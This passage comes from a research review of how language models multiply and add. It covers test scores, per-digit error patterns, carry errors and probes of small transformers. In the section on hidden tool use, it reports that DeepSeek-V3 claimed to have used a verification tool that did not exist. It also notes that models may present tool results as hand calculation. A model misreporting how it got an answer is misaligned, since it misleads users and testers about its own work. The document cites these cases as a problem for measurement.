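The choice of numbers is a bigger weakness. Most of the factors are runs of consecutive digits, such as 123,456, that people often type as examples. Their products are likely to appear in training text, so a model might recall all or part of an answer. Some of the 2025 scores look suspiciously high for this reason. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's other models, GPT-4o among them, got the first five problems right, including the 6×6 one. But GPT-4o got only 2 of 30 right on Zhang and Graf's 5×5 problems and struggled at four digits in Deng's tests.

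Five attempts at a single problem are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. A model that is right 80% of the time would get all five right about one time in three. Repeating one problem also can't show how a model does on others of the same length. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave models up to 32 attempts at each of 50 problems per setting, which makes it easier to tell hard problems from unlucky attempts.

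Like Zhang and Graf, Anand found in 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 did better than R1. This makes it less likely that R1's low score came from a mistake in just one study. But both results may have the same cause, such as a default limit on output length, and seven patterned problems aren't enough to show which model multiplies better.

### Ten digits and beyond

Tests that reach ten digits find different limits, but several fall between seven and eleven digits. Deng's threshold for o1 was nine digits, and R1's results were mixed from seven to eleven. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Gemini 3.1 Pro began to fail at nine or ten digits. GPT-5's limit is probably higher, since it made errors on only about 2% of a set that included many long factors.

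R1's failures beyond 12×12 may be due as much to the token limit as to the model. A 12×12 problem involves 144 single-digit products, and some models in the tests by Kreitner and colleagues used as many as 30,000 tokens on one calculation. A limit of 32,000 tokens could therefore cut off some attempts at the longest problems, especially if the model checks its work several times. To distinguish the two causes, a test would have to count attempts that ran out of tokens separately from those that ended with a wrong answer.

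We found no test of a model released since June 2026 on factors of 10 or more digits. The June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math* stops at nine digits. Bolton and colleagues (October 2026) tested only direct answers, on problems up to 3×4 digits. We therefore don't know at what length the newest reasoning models begin to fail when they work without tools.

### Hidden tool use

Some chat apps let a model run code without the user asking, so a correct answer may come from Python instead of long multiplication. According to a reply in the Understanding AI comments, GPT-4o can write and run Python scripts and sometimes does so when it recognizes a math problem.

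Even occasional tool use distorts the accuracy curve. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of problems right unaided and calls an infallible calculator on a random share *t*. Its measured accuracy is then *t* + (1 − *t*)·*a*. If it gets 10% right unaided at some length and uses the calculator half the time, it scores 55%. At the same rate of tool use, the distortion is largest where unaided accuracy is lowest. If the model also calls the calculator more often for longer numbers, measured accuracy could stay flat while unaided accuracy falls sharply.

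The surest way to rule out hidden tools is to run a model with published weights on one's own computer, without a code interpreter or calculator. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has published weights, and with maximum reasoning it had a partial-credit score of 95.8 on the multiplication problems set by Kreitner and colleagues. Anyone with suitable hardware can repeat that test. The score makes it more plausible that GPT-5 did similarly well without a calculator.

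When a model is available only through a company's service, a tester has to combine weaker checks. One is to use the programming interface with every tool switched off, instead of the chat product, though this still relies on the company's account of what its service does. Instructing the model not to use tools, as Kreitner and colleagues did, is weaker still because the model may ignore the instruction.

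A model's own account of how it got an answer doesn't reliably show whether it used a tool. In *LLM Mental Math*, DeepSeek-V3 claimed to have checked a product with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist. A model could also use a real tool and describe the result as hand calculation.

Token counts and errors are more reliable evidence of whether a model multiplied by hand or used a calculator. Multiplying longer numbers by hand takes more steps, so the token count should rise with operand length, while a calculator call takes roughly the same small number of tokens each time. Errors that become more common with length also point to hand calculation. In Deng's tests, o1 struggled beyond nine digits, so on this evidence it can't have been using a calculator consistently.

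A hidden calculator is hardest to rule out when a model scores perfectly, because there are no errors to examine. This applies to o1, which got 30 out of 30 on the 5×5 problems, and to the three models that got 35 out of 35 in 2026. GPT-5's 97.8% leaves few errors to examine, but its 14.2% with minimal reasoning is some evidence against a calculator. It should have scored far more than that if it had been free to call a calculator at both settings. A hidden calculator could explain the difference only if GPT-5 had access to it, or chose to use it, mainly when it reasoned at length.

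## Which digits of the product are wrong

Researchers who score each digit of a product separately find that models trained to multiply usually get the first and last digits right and make most of their errors in between.

### Accuracy by position

Chunyuan Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply numbers of three to five digits and give the product directly. They put a space between digits so that each digit became its own token. Accuracy was above 95% at both ends of the product but only about 10% in the middle, roughly what random guessing among ten digits would score.

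The dip was deeper for five-digit factors than for three-digit ones, and it persisted when the researchers increased the training set tenfold, from 6,480 problems to 64,800. The larger set covers only 8% of possible 3×3 problems and a tiny fraction of 5×5 ones, so the result doesn't show what much more training data would do.

Deng and colleagues found that accuracy falls from right to left across the product but recovers at the left end. Earlier researchers had assumed that it would fall steadily, because carries move from right to left.

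GPT-4 and ChatGPT showed a related pattern in 2023 without any special training. Dziri and colleagues found that when these models gave a wrong answer, they often still got the first digits, the last digits, the size of the product or its number of trailing zeros right. Such answers look plausible. For example, rounding the factors and multiplying their last digits does not reveal the error in 592 × 392 = 231,964, where the correct product is 232,064.

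A model that follows the schoolbook method but occasionally makes a mistake would also get mostly middle digits wrong, so a U-shaped curve doesn't by itself show that a model is using shortcuts. The single wrong carry behind 231,964, for example, leaves the digits at both ends correct. Accuracy near 10% on the middle digits is more suggestive of shortcuts, because it is hardly better than guessing.

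### What a few digits reveal about a product

To predict which parts of an answer a model could get right without the full calculation, Dziri and colleagues used a measure called relative information gain:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is one digit of the product and X is one or more digits of the factors. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures in bits how uncertain the digit is before anything is known about the factors. It equals −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability that Y is the digit y. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. The result is 0 if X gives no information about Y and 1 if X determines Y.

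The units digit is easy to work out by hand. Ten equally likely digits would have an entropy of 3.32 bits, but 27 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits give a product ending in 0. This makes the units digit slightly more predictable, with an entropy of 3.03 bits. Now suppose only the last digit of one factor is known:

- If it is 0, the product ends in 0, and no uncertainty remains.
- If it is 5, the product ends in 0 or 5, which leaves 1 bit.
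- If it is 2, 4, 6 or 8, five endings are equally likely, which leaves 2.32 bits.
- If it is 1, 3, 7 or 9, all ten endings are equally likely, which leaves 3.32 bits.

The average is 2.36 bits, so the relative information gain is (3.03 − 2.36) / 3.03, or about 0.22. Knowing the last digits of both factors removes all the uncertainty, so the gain is 1. The table shows the main values that Dziri and colleagues calculated.

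| Digit of the product | Known digits of the factors | 2×2 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First digit of one factor | 0.198 | 0.199 |
| First | First digits of both | 0.788 | 0.793 |
| Second | First digits of both | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| Tens | Last digits of both | 0.110 | 0.101 |
| Units | Last digit of one factor | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Units | Last digits of both | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The factors in 592 × 392 start with 5 and 3. The product of any two three-digit numbers that start with these digits lies between 150,000 and 239,001, so its first digit must be 1 or 2, but its second digit could be anything except 4. The leading digits of the factors therefore constrain the first digit of the product much more than the second.

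Knowing one or two digits of the factors barely helps predict the middle digits of the product. Outside the product's first two and last two digits, no single factor digit or pair of factor digits has a relative information gain above 0.01. A 3×3 product written with six places has two such middle digits, and a 5×5 product has six out of ten. The digits at the ends stay equally easy as the factors grow, but they make up a smaller share of the product.

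A value of 0.79 for the first digit means that about 0.6 bits of uncertainty remain, not that accuracy is 79%. That is too much uncertainty to guess the digit correctly 95% of the time, so the models that Deng and colleagues trained must have used more than the first digit of each factor. Rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400, for example, also uses the second digits.

Deng and colleagues used a similar measure. They replaced all but a few digits of the factors with zeros, multiplied the results and counted how often a given digit of the product was still right. The units digit of the product depends only on the units digits of the factors. The tens digit of 48 × 39 = 1,872 is harder because it depends on three numbers: 4 × 9 = 36, 8 × 3 = 24 and a carry of 7, which add up to 67. Leaving out any one of them gives the wrong digit.

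The researchers concluded that models first learn the rules that need the fewest input digits, which work for the first and last digits of the product, and only later learn rules that combine more input digits. This fits the U-shaped curve. But both measures describe only the multiplication problem, so they can't show which input digits a model used.

Deng and colleagues tried to test this more directly with partial products, such as 48 × 9 in the problem 48 × 39. They reasoned that if a model multiplies using partial products, training it on them should improve its multiplication. They trained both models on the partial products from four multiplication methods, and multiplication accuracy fell in all eight cases, by between 0.2 and 20.3 percentage points. This is only weak evidence that the models don't use partial products, because training on one narrow task can damage performance on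 another, and three of the four drops for Llama were under 3 points.

### Why Llama 2 missed an easy last digit

Gambardella and colleagues seem to contradict the U-shaped result. They found that Llama 2 could confidently predict the first digit of 592 × 392 but not the last, although the last digit requires only computing 2 × 2.

Researchers tested the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 without any further training. The prompt contained two solved multiplications, then a problem whose product starts with 2 and ends with 4. To measure confidence, they ran each model 100 times with a random 10% of its internal units switched off (dropout) and counted how often each digit came up. Both models usually gave the correct first digit, but they gave the correct last digit in only about 20% of runs.

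Then they supplied the first five digits, 23206, and asked for only the last one. Confidence in the correct digit, 4, doubled for the smaller model and more than tripled for the larger one. They repeated the test on other problems, ten for each combination of operand lengths, and added another open model, Mistral-7B. The table gives the average confidence in the correct digit, where 1 is certainty.

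| Model and digit | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, first digit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2-7B, last digit | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2-7B, last digit after correct earlier digits | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B, first digit | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2-13B, last digit | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2-13B, last digit after correct earlier digits | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
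| Mistral-7B, first digit | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B, last digit | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B, last digit after correct earlier digits | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

At 5×5, both Llama models were close to random guessing on the last digit. Always answering 0 would have done better.

The models may have failed on 592 × 392 partly because they wrote too few digits. Where the sixth digit belonged, the most common output was the end of the answer. The two solved examples in the prompt, 111 × 472 = 52,392 and 362 × 194 = 70,228, have five-digit products, while 592 × 392 has a six-digit one. The models may have copied the length of the examples and stopped before the units digit.

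Length probably explains less of the averages in the table, for which the researchers generated the examples at random. About 83% of products of two n-digit numbers have 2n digits, so the examples and the answer would usually have had the same length. An answer could still be one digit too short or too long, which would put its last digit in the wrong place.

It is surprising that correct earlier digits help, since the units digit doesn't depend on them. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that writing a wrong digit changes the model's internal state in a way that makes further errors more likely. Another possibility is that the correct digits help the model keep track of its place in the answer. The researchers didn't try supplying the correct number of earlier digits with wrong values, which would help distinguish these explanations.

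The two studies agree about the first digit but differ on the last, mainly because of training. Deng and colleagues trained their models on thousands of multiplications in one layout, which is enough to learn that the final digit depends only on the last digits of the factors. Llama 2 had only two examples. Tokenization is an unlikely cause, because all the models in both studies handled each digit as a separate token.

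The gap between the two studies may also depend on whether the model continued from its own earlier digits or from correct ones. Gambardella and colleagues report results for each case separately, while Deng and colleagues don't specify which they used. But even after correct digits, Llama 2-13B reached only 0.43 at 5×5, far below the 95% that Deng and colleagues report, so this difference can't account for the whole gap.

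### The order in which networks learn the digits

Researchers who train a network from scratch can track when it learns each digit. Bai and colleagues did this with the small two-layer transformer described earlier. It trained on 80,800 problems, about one in a thousand of all 4×4 problems, and after ordinary training it answered fewer than 1% of 4×4 problems correctly.

The network quickly learned the units and tens digits, then the leading digit, and eventually the hundreds digit. It never learned the other four digits, even with nearly five times as many passes through the training data. A larger network with 12 layers did not learn them either.

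About 81% of the individual digits were right, so answers averaged about 1.5 wrong digits out of eight. If the network always got the four learned digits right, it must have gotten the four middle digits right about 62% of the time. That is well above guessing, so the network had learned something about the middle digits, but not enough to get a whole product right.

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit by four-digit problems, with the leading digit first and zeros added to give every number a fixed length. Without spaces between digits, the model got 1% of products exactly right. With spaces, three training runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%. The remaining errors were mostly in the two central digits of the product, where the wrong digit was usually off by one.

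The table compares the order in which the networks learned the eight digits. The "running total" column refers to a second experiment by Bai and colleagues, explained below.

| Digit | Products in its column | Bai: ordinary training | Bai: with running total | Satariyan: with spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | Early | Early | First |
| Tens | 2 | Early | Early | Second |
| Hundreds | 3 | Later | Later | Third |
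| Thousands | 4 | Never | Later | Last |
| Ten thousands | 3 | Never | Later | Last |
| Hundred thousands | 2 | Never | Last | Third |
| Millions | 1 | Never | Later | Second |
| Ten millions (leading) | 0 (carry only) | Early | Early | First |

The number of single-digit products in a column only partly explains this order. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network to multiply five-digit numbers by a single digit, so no column had more than one product. The network still learned the two end digits first and the four middle digits later. The middle digits were harder because the network had to add an incoming carry to a product and pass on a new one. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also reports that transformers learn each digit of such products partly independently of the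 others.

Deng and colleagues also separated the digits with spaces, yet their models' accuracy on the middle digits was close to chance. They used far fewer problems, and they fine-tuned existing language models by training only a small number of added parameters. Satariyan and colleagues ran the version without spaces only once, so the exact size of the improvement from adding spaces is uncertain.

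### What the failed network was missing

Bai and colleagues compared their failed network with the one that reached 100% accuracy after training on written steps that they gradually removed. They changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the product. In the successful network, the middle digits of the product responded to all the factor digits they should depend on, while the failed network's middle digits did not respond to some of these.

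The researchers also used a linear formula to estimate each column's total, including the carry, from the networks' internal activity. The estimates were much more accurate for the successful network. That network's first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer then collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. This shows that a transformer can multiply by using partial products.

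Bai and colleagues then trained a two-layer network in the ordinary way, but with an extra task. At each digit of the answer, the network also had to predict the column's running total, meaning its column sum plus the incoming carry. The training procedure minimized

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (error in the running total)²

where the ordinary loss measures errors in predicting the next token and λ sets the weight of the extra task. The squared error is an average over the eight digits and two parts of the network. With this addition, the network got 99% of 4×4 problems right without ever seeing written steps. Two layers were therefore enough for the calculation, and the earlier failure came from the training method.

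Satariyan and colleagues found similar information inside their network. They paired problems with nearly the same column sum but different incoming carries, and copied the network's internal activity from one problem to the other at the space just before the thousands digit. In up to 84% of cases, the digit changed to the one that the other carry would give. The network was therefore using information stored at that space, which could have been either the carry alone or the whole running total, because the column sums in each pair were almost the same.

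They suggest that spaces help because the network can use each one to prepare the next digit. Without spaces, the same position has to both represent one digit and predict the next. The spaces also give the network extra rounds of computation, which might help on their own, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Baherwani and colleagues had the same difficulty explaining why filler text improves direct answers in much larger models.

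### Does the difficulty come from the layout?

Bai and colleagues attribute their network's failure to long-range dependencies, in which a middle digit depends on many digits that are far apart in the text. Wei traces these dependencies to the way the problem is posed and calls them a "mirage", meaning a difficulty that disappears under another arrangement that also allows a simpler rule that works on longer problems.

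Wei's evidence is the 321-parameter network described earlier. At each step, values move one cell diagonally across the grid toward the first column, where carries pass to the neighboring cell. The longest test numbers had 4,096 bits (up to 1,234 decimal digits), 683 times the longest training length.

But Wei's grid supplies the products already in position, so Wei's model doesn't have to find and store the right products, which Bai and colleagues' failed network didn't learn to do. The experiment also used only binary numbers. Wei expects decimal multiplication to remain a local process with a more elaborate encoding, but did not test this.

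The transformer that Wei tested failed on larger grids, and four other networks, including a different type of sequence model called Mamba, failed in the same way. Wei's own network takes about as many steps as there are bits in each factor, so it does more computation for longer numbers, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Wei's findings conflict less with those of Bai and colleagues than they first appear to. Bai and colleagues show that an ordinary transformer, trained in the usual way on digits written in a line, fails to learn the necessary dependencies. Wei shows that a different network and a different layout of the digits can avoid those dependencies.

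Results from transformers on ordinary decimal problems support a more modest version of Wei's claim. Adding spaces made Satariyan and colleagues' network accurate, and zero-padding and reversing the answers did the same for Shen and colleagues' network. Qiu and colleagues also reached more than 99.9% accuracy on 5×5 problems with a very small transformer. Wei attributes that result to a combination of techniques, such as reversing the answer, adding layers and moving from short problems to long ones. These changes worked at fixed lengths, so they don't show that the networks learned a method that works for numbers of any length.

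### How far these results apply to frontier models

In small networks trained to give the product directly, the middle digits are the hardest to learn, and whether a network learns them at all can depend on the training data and layout. Large models don't necessarily fail at the same length. Several scored above 90% on 4×4 problems in Baherwani and colleagues' direct-answer test.

It is also unclear from those scores how the large models found the middle digits. The models might store running totals, as the successful small networks seem to do, or combine several approximate methods. Baherwani and colleagues scored only whole products, so their results can't show whether the remaining errors are in the middle digits.

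The U-shaped curve may look different in models that write several digits at once. The small networks predicted each digit separately, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 use tokens of up to three digits, so they could write 232064 as 232 followed by 064. The last token would then contain the hundreds, tens and units digits, and an error in the hundreds column could lead the model to a token with the wrong units digit as well.

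Reasoning models differ even more, because they can calculate the digits in any order before they write the answer. Which digits are wrong depends on where the model makes a mistake in its working. If both operands end in 2, for example, getting 2 × 2 wrong would make the units digit wrong, although that is the easiest digit for a trained model that answers directly.

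## Errors at carries

The middle columns of a product collect the most single-digit products and also receive large carries, so a mistake in either can make a middle digit wrong. Carry errors are easier to isolate in addition of two numbers, where every carry is 0 or 1 and each column holds only two digits. A reader can often tell from a wrong digit whether the model dropped a carry.

### Close carries and shifted numbers

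Bie and colleagues at Google gave each model 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. They then sorted the wrong answers by type.

A close carry is a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10, so an error of one can change the carry. In 147 + 255 = 402, the units column totals 12 and carries 1, so the tens column totals 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 and also carries 1. A model that misses the carry from the tens column writes 3 as its first digit instead of 4.

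The researchers classified each wrong answer by its leftmost wrong digit. They called the error a close-carry error if that digit was one too low and the column to its right totaled 10, or if it was one too high and the column to its right totaled 9. In a random addition, about 19% of columns total 9 or 10, so a random wrong digit in a random column would fit the definition only about 2% of the time.

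In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting one number by up to ten places. About one random answer in 50,000 would meet this criterion.

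The table shows the percentage of each model's errors that fit either definition. It also gives the most common shift among misaligned answers, which the paper does not state for GPT-5.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors explained (%) | Most common shift (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 87.9 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9 | – |
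| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6 | 1 |

These percentages overstate the role of carries. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, but most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Across all the models, 9,347 answers fit only the close-carry definition, 8,081 fit only the misalignment definition and 543 fit both. Even in addition, carries account for only a little over half of the errors that fit either definition.

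### GPT-5's three-digit cycle

GPT-5's higher accuracy at lengths divisible by three reflects fewer misalignments. At other lengths, a number's last token holds only one or two digits. A 20-digit number, for example, fills six three-digit tokens and leaves two digits for the seventh.

Bie and colleagues found the same three-digit cycle in the misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in those of the Gemini and Gemma models. The most common shift is one token wide, which is three places for GPT-4o and Claude and one place for Gemini and Gemma. This suggests that the models match up the wrong tokens.

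It isn't clear why a short token should cause this. Both numbers in each problem had the same length, so the tokenizer split them the same way and their tokens lined up. The models that read one digit at a time made more of these errors overall, so reading that way doesn't prevent misalignment.

### Problems with 15 close carries

Bie and colleagues also asked whether a model is equally likely to fail at each close carry. They selected additions with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and kept only the answers that were correct or contained a close-carry error. Reading each answer from the left, they counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake.

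If the model fails at each close carry independently with the same probability p, the number it gets right before its first mistake follows a geometric distribution, in which the probability of getting exactly i right is p(1−p)^i. For each model, p was set so that the predicted share of wrong answers matched the real one.

Suppose a model gets half of these problems wrong. Then (1−p)^15 = 0.5, so p is about 4.5%. The model should make its first mistake at the leftmost close carry in 4.5% of problems and at the rightmost one in 2.4%. The rate falls gradually between them only because fewer answers are still correct at each successive carry.

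The observed distributions were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. But several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry. Bie and colleagues connect this to the models' higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

The test shows that the risk of a first mistake stays roughly constant as the model moves through a long sum, which is some evidence against sudden failure partway along. It doesn't show that mistakes are fully independent, because it stops at the first one and so can't show whether one mistake makes another more likely. It also leaves out misaligned answers, which make up most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

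### Looking one column ahead

Carries that depend on columns further right are hard for a model that writes from the left, because it must work out each carry before it writes the digits that produce it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look only one column ahead. For the first digit of 147 + 255, such a model uses only the hundreds and tens digits. The tens digits add up to 9, so the tens column carries only if the units column does, and the model has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

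Researchers tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, on sums of two three-digit numbers. Both models did well when the tens digits added up to less than 9 or more than 9. Both struggled when the total was exactly 9, whether the correct carry into the hundreds column was 1, as in 246 + 155 = 401, or 0, as in 256 + 142 = 398. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the tens and units digits from the models' internal activity as the models wrote the hundreds digit. The classifiers could often identify the tens digit, but they identified the units digit less than 24% of the time.

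Baeumel and colleagues also use the hypothesis to predict overall accuracy on the first digit. Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and models have to guess only when the total is 9, so they should get the first digit right (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4% of the time. Gemma scored 97.1% without a solved example and 98.0% with one, while Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%.

That calculation treats all 19 totals as equally likely, but a total of 9 is the most common, occurring in 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Guessing in those cases should therefore lower accuracy to about 95%, and three of the four scores are clearly above that. If all the errors Gemma made without an example came from totals of 9, it got about 29% of those cases wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models seem to have some information about the units column, though not enough to be reliable.

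### Carry potential

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account in which the model looks at every column to the right but sees them imprecisely. They define the carry potential of a digit as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on, all before carrying. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 12, so Φ = 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 and the carry is 1.

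Suppose the model estimates Φ with a random error that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then rounds its estimate down. Let δ be the fractional part of Φ. The model gets a carry that is too small if its error is below −δ, and one that is too large if its error is at least 1 − δ. Write Q(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The chance of a wrong carry is then

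P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

The formula leaves out the rare cases in which the carry is wrong by two or more. For 147 + 255 with σ = 0.05, δ is 0.02. The chance of a missing carry is Q(0.4), or 34%, and the chance of an extra one is practically zero. The table shows the results of the same formula for the hundreds digits of other sums.

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Units digits add up to | Φ | Correct carry | Predicted chance of error |
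|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 + 141 | 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 4% |
| 256 + 142 | 9 | 8 | 0.98 | 0 | 34% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 12 | 1.02 | 1 | 34% |
| 149 + 259 | 9 | 18 | 1.08 | 1 | 5% |
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 10 | 1.40 | 1 | Below 0.01% |

A model that looks only one column ahead would have the same uncertainty in each of the first four cases. With a noisy estimate, the risk of error depends on how close Φ is to a whole number. When the tens digits add to 9 and the units digits are random, the formula gives an average error rate of about 27%. This is close to the 29% inferred from Gemma's score, but the agreement may be a coincidence because σ = 0.05 comes from a different model on a different task.

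Wen and colleagues obtained that value of σ by testing Qwen3-4B on 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. Errors peaked where Φ was near a whole number and almost disappeared halfway between whole numbers. The formula fitted this pattern well, with an R² of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. In a sample of 705 wrong digits, 657 were off by one.

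Another test examined whether the carry was the weak point. It used classifiers trained to read a column's digit sum and carry potential from Qwen3-4B's internal activity, and used the two readings to correct the model's answers. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised digit accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while replacing the digit-sum reading with the true sum raised it only to 90.5%. This indicates that on addition problems, the model usually adds the digits in a column correctly and has more trouble with the carry.

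The noise grew quickly with the number of terms being added, from σ = 0.12 for four terms to σ = 0.25 for five. At σ = 0.25, the formula predicts a 5% error rate even when Φ is exactly halfway between two whole numbers, so the model could get almost any carry wrong. A multiplication column can contain many more than five terms.

### From addition to multiplication

Carries are harder to anticipate in multiplication than in addition because they can take more values. In a 2×2 problem, the units column can pass on any carry up to 8. Without this carry, a model can determine the next one only if the products in the tens column add up to a number ending in 0 or 1. In a 3×3 problem, the carry into the hundreds column can be as large as 17, so looking only one column ahead is never enough to determine the thousands digit. By this standard, almost every column of a product involves a close carry.

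Carry potential can still be defined for multiplication. For the thousands digit of 592 × 392, the column sums to the right are 97, 36 and 4, so Φ = 9.7 + 0.36 + 0.004 = 10.064, only slightly above 10. If a model's estimate of Φ had a normally distributed error with σ = 0.05, the model would have a 10% chance of taking the carry as 9 and writing 1 instead of 2 in the thousands place.

Bolton and colleagues tested whether the noisy-carry formula fits real multiplication errors. They gave five small models the same 16,991 problems, ranging from 1×1 to 3×4 digits, and had them answer immediately. They fitted the formula to the digit errors that the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B made on 2×2-digit problems.

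The best fit had σ = 0.13 and an R² of −1.74, so its squared errors were 2.74 times those of a flat line. A best fit can be worse than a flat line because σ controls both the height and the shape of the curve. At σ = 0.13, the formula predicts a 50% error rate at whole numbers and almost no errors halfway between them, but the actual errors were spread over the whole range.

This is good evidence that the formula doesn't describe 2×2 problems, but such problems may be an unfair test of it. For the tens digit of a product, Φ is the product of the two units digits divided by 10. If those digits are 4 and 5, Φ is exactly 2, and the formula predicts an error half the time, but a model that reliably multiplies 4 by 5 should get that carry right. Wen and colleagues also found that the first and last digits of sums did not follow the usual pattern, and those positions make up at least half of the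 three or four digits in a 2×2 product. A test on longer products would be fairer, but it would need a more accurate model.

Bolton and colleagues also compared accuracy by the number of columns that produce a carry. Accuracy was highest with none, lower with one or two, and lowest with more than two. This pattern held at every length except 3×4, where random problems without carries are too rare to judge it.

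Comparing accuracy on problems with and without carries doesn't isolate the effect of carries. Problems without carries contain mostly small digits and zeros, as in 40 × 22, so their single-digit products are also easier. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare problems with similar products in each column but different incoming carries.

### Wrong digits with the right parity

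Bolton and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 3,542 tens digits Qwen3.5-2B got wrong had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. Random errors would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity.

A carry that is off by one changes the parity of the digit it is added to. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, the tens column totals 67, including a carry of 7. A carry of 6 or 8 would make the tens digit 6 or 8, both even. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits for such a problem would nearly always be odd (1, 3, 5 or 9). A single off-by-one carry can therefore account for at most 7.3% of its wrong tens digits.

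A model could get the parity of the tens digit right without working out the carry, because the parity depends only on the remainders of the two factors after division by 20. For 48 and 39 these are 8 and 19, and 8 × 19 = 152 has an odd tens digit, as does the full product, 1,872. There are 400 pairs of such remainders, compared with 10,000 pairs of two-digit endings that determine the exact digit. This explanation is less convincing for the hundreds digit, whose parity depends on 40,000 pairs of remainders. Yet in 3×3 problems, 91% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong hundreds digits also had the right parity.

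The error may also depend on how the network represents digits. Bai and colleagues found that their successful small network arranged the ten digits like the corners of a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Neighbors on each pentagon differ by 4 or 6, so a small internal error could change the digit by an even amount. Satariyan and colleagues found that their network placed the digits on a circle in numerical order, where a small error leads to the next digit up or down. If Qwen3.5-2B used a prism, its wrong digits should most often be off by 4 or 6, but Bolton and colleagues report only that most were off by an even number.

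The pattern is not common to all small models, as the table shows.

| Model | Problems correct (%) | Wrong tens digits with the right parity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0 | 45.2 |

Gemma and Llama kept the parity right only at chance level. Llama's three-digit tokens don't seem to be the reason, because the pattern still did not appear when the researchers put spaces between the digits. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may be too inaccurate to show the pattern, with answers to longer problems that are close to guesses. However, Qwen3.5-2B still showed the pattern on 3×3 problems, although it got only 26.5% of them right. The most accurate of the five models kept the parity right much less often than Qwen3.5-2B, so keeping it right isn't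 a sign of better multiplication.

Errors in the highest columns look different because most are off by one. This was true of 64% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong ten-thousands digits and 85% of its wrong hundred-thousands digits. These percentages come from fewer errors, because only the longest problems have digits in those columns. Bolton and colleagues attribute the off-by-one errors to noise in the carries, but a rough estimate of the product's size would also produce them, and the model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

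### How much carries explain

The best evidence for carry errors in multiplication comes from the 4×4 network trained by Satariyan and colleagues, whose remaining errors were mostly off by one. In a follow-up to the copying experiment described earlier, the thousands digit changed by exactly the difference between the two problems' carries in at least 95% of cases. But an off-by-one digit doesn't prove that the carry was wrong, because the network could have computed the right total and then output a neighboring digit on its circle.

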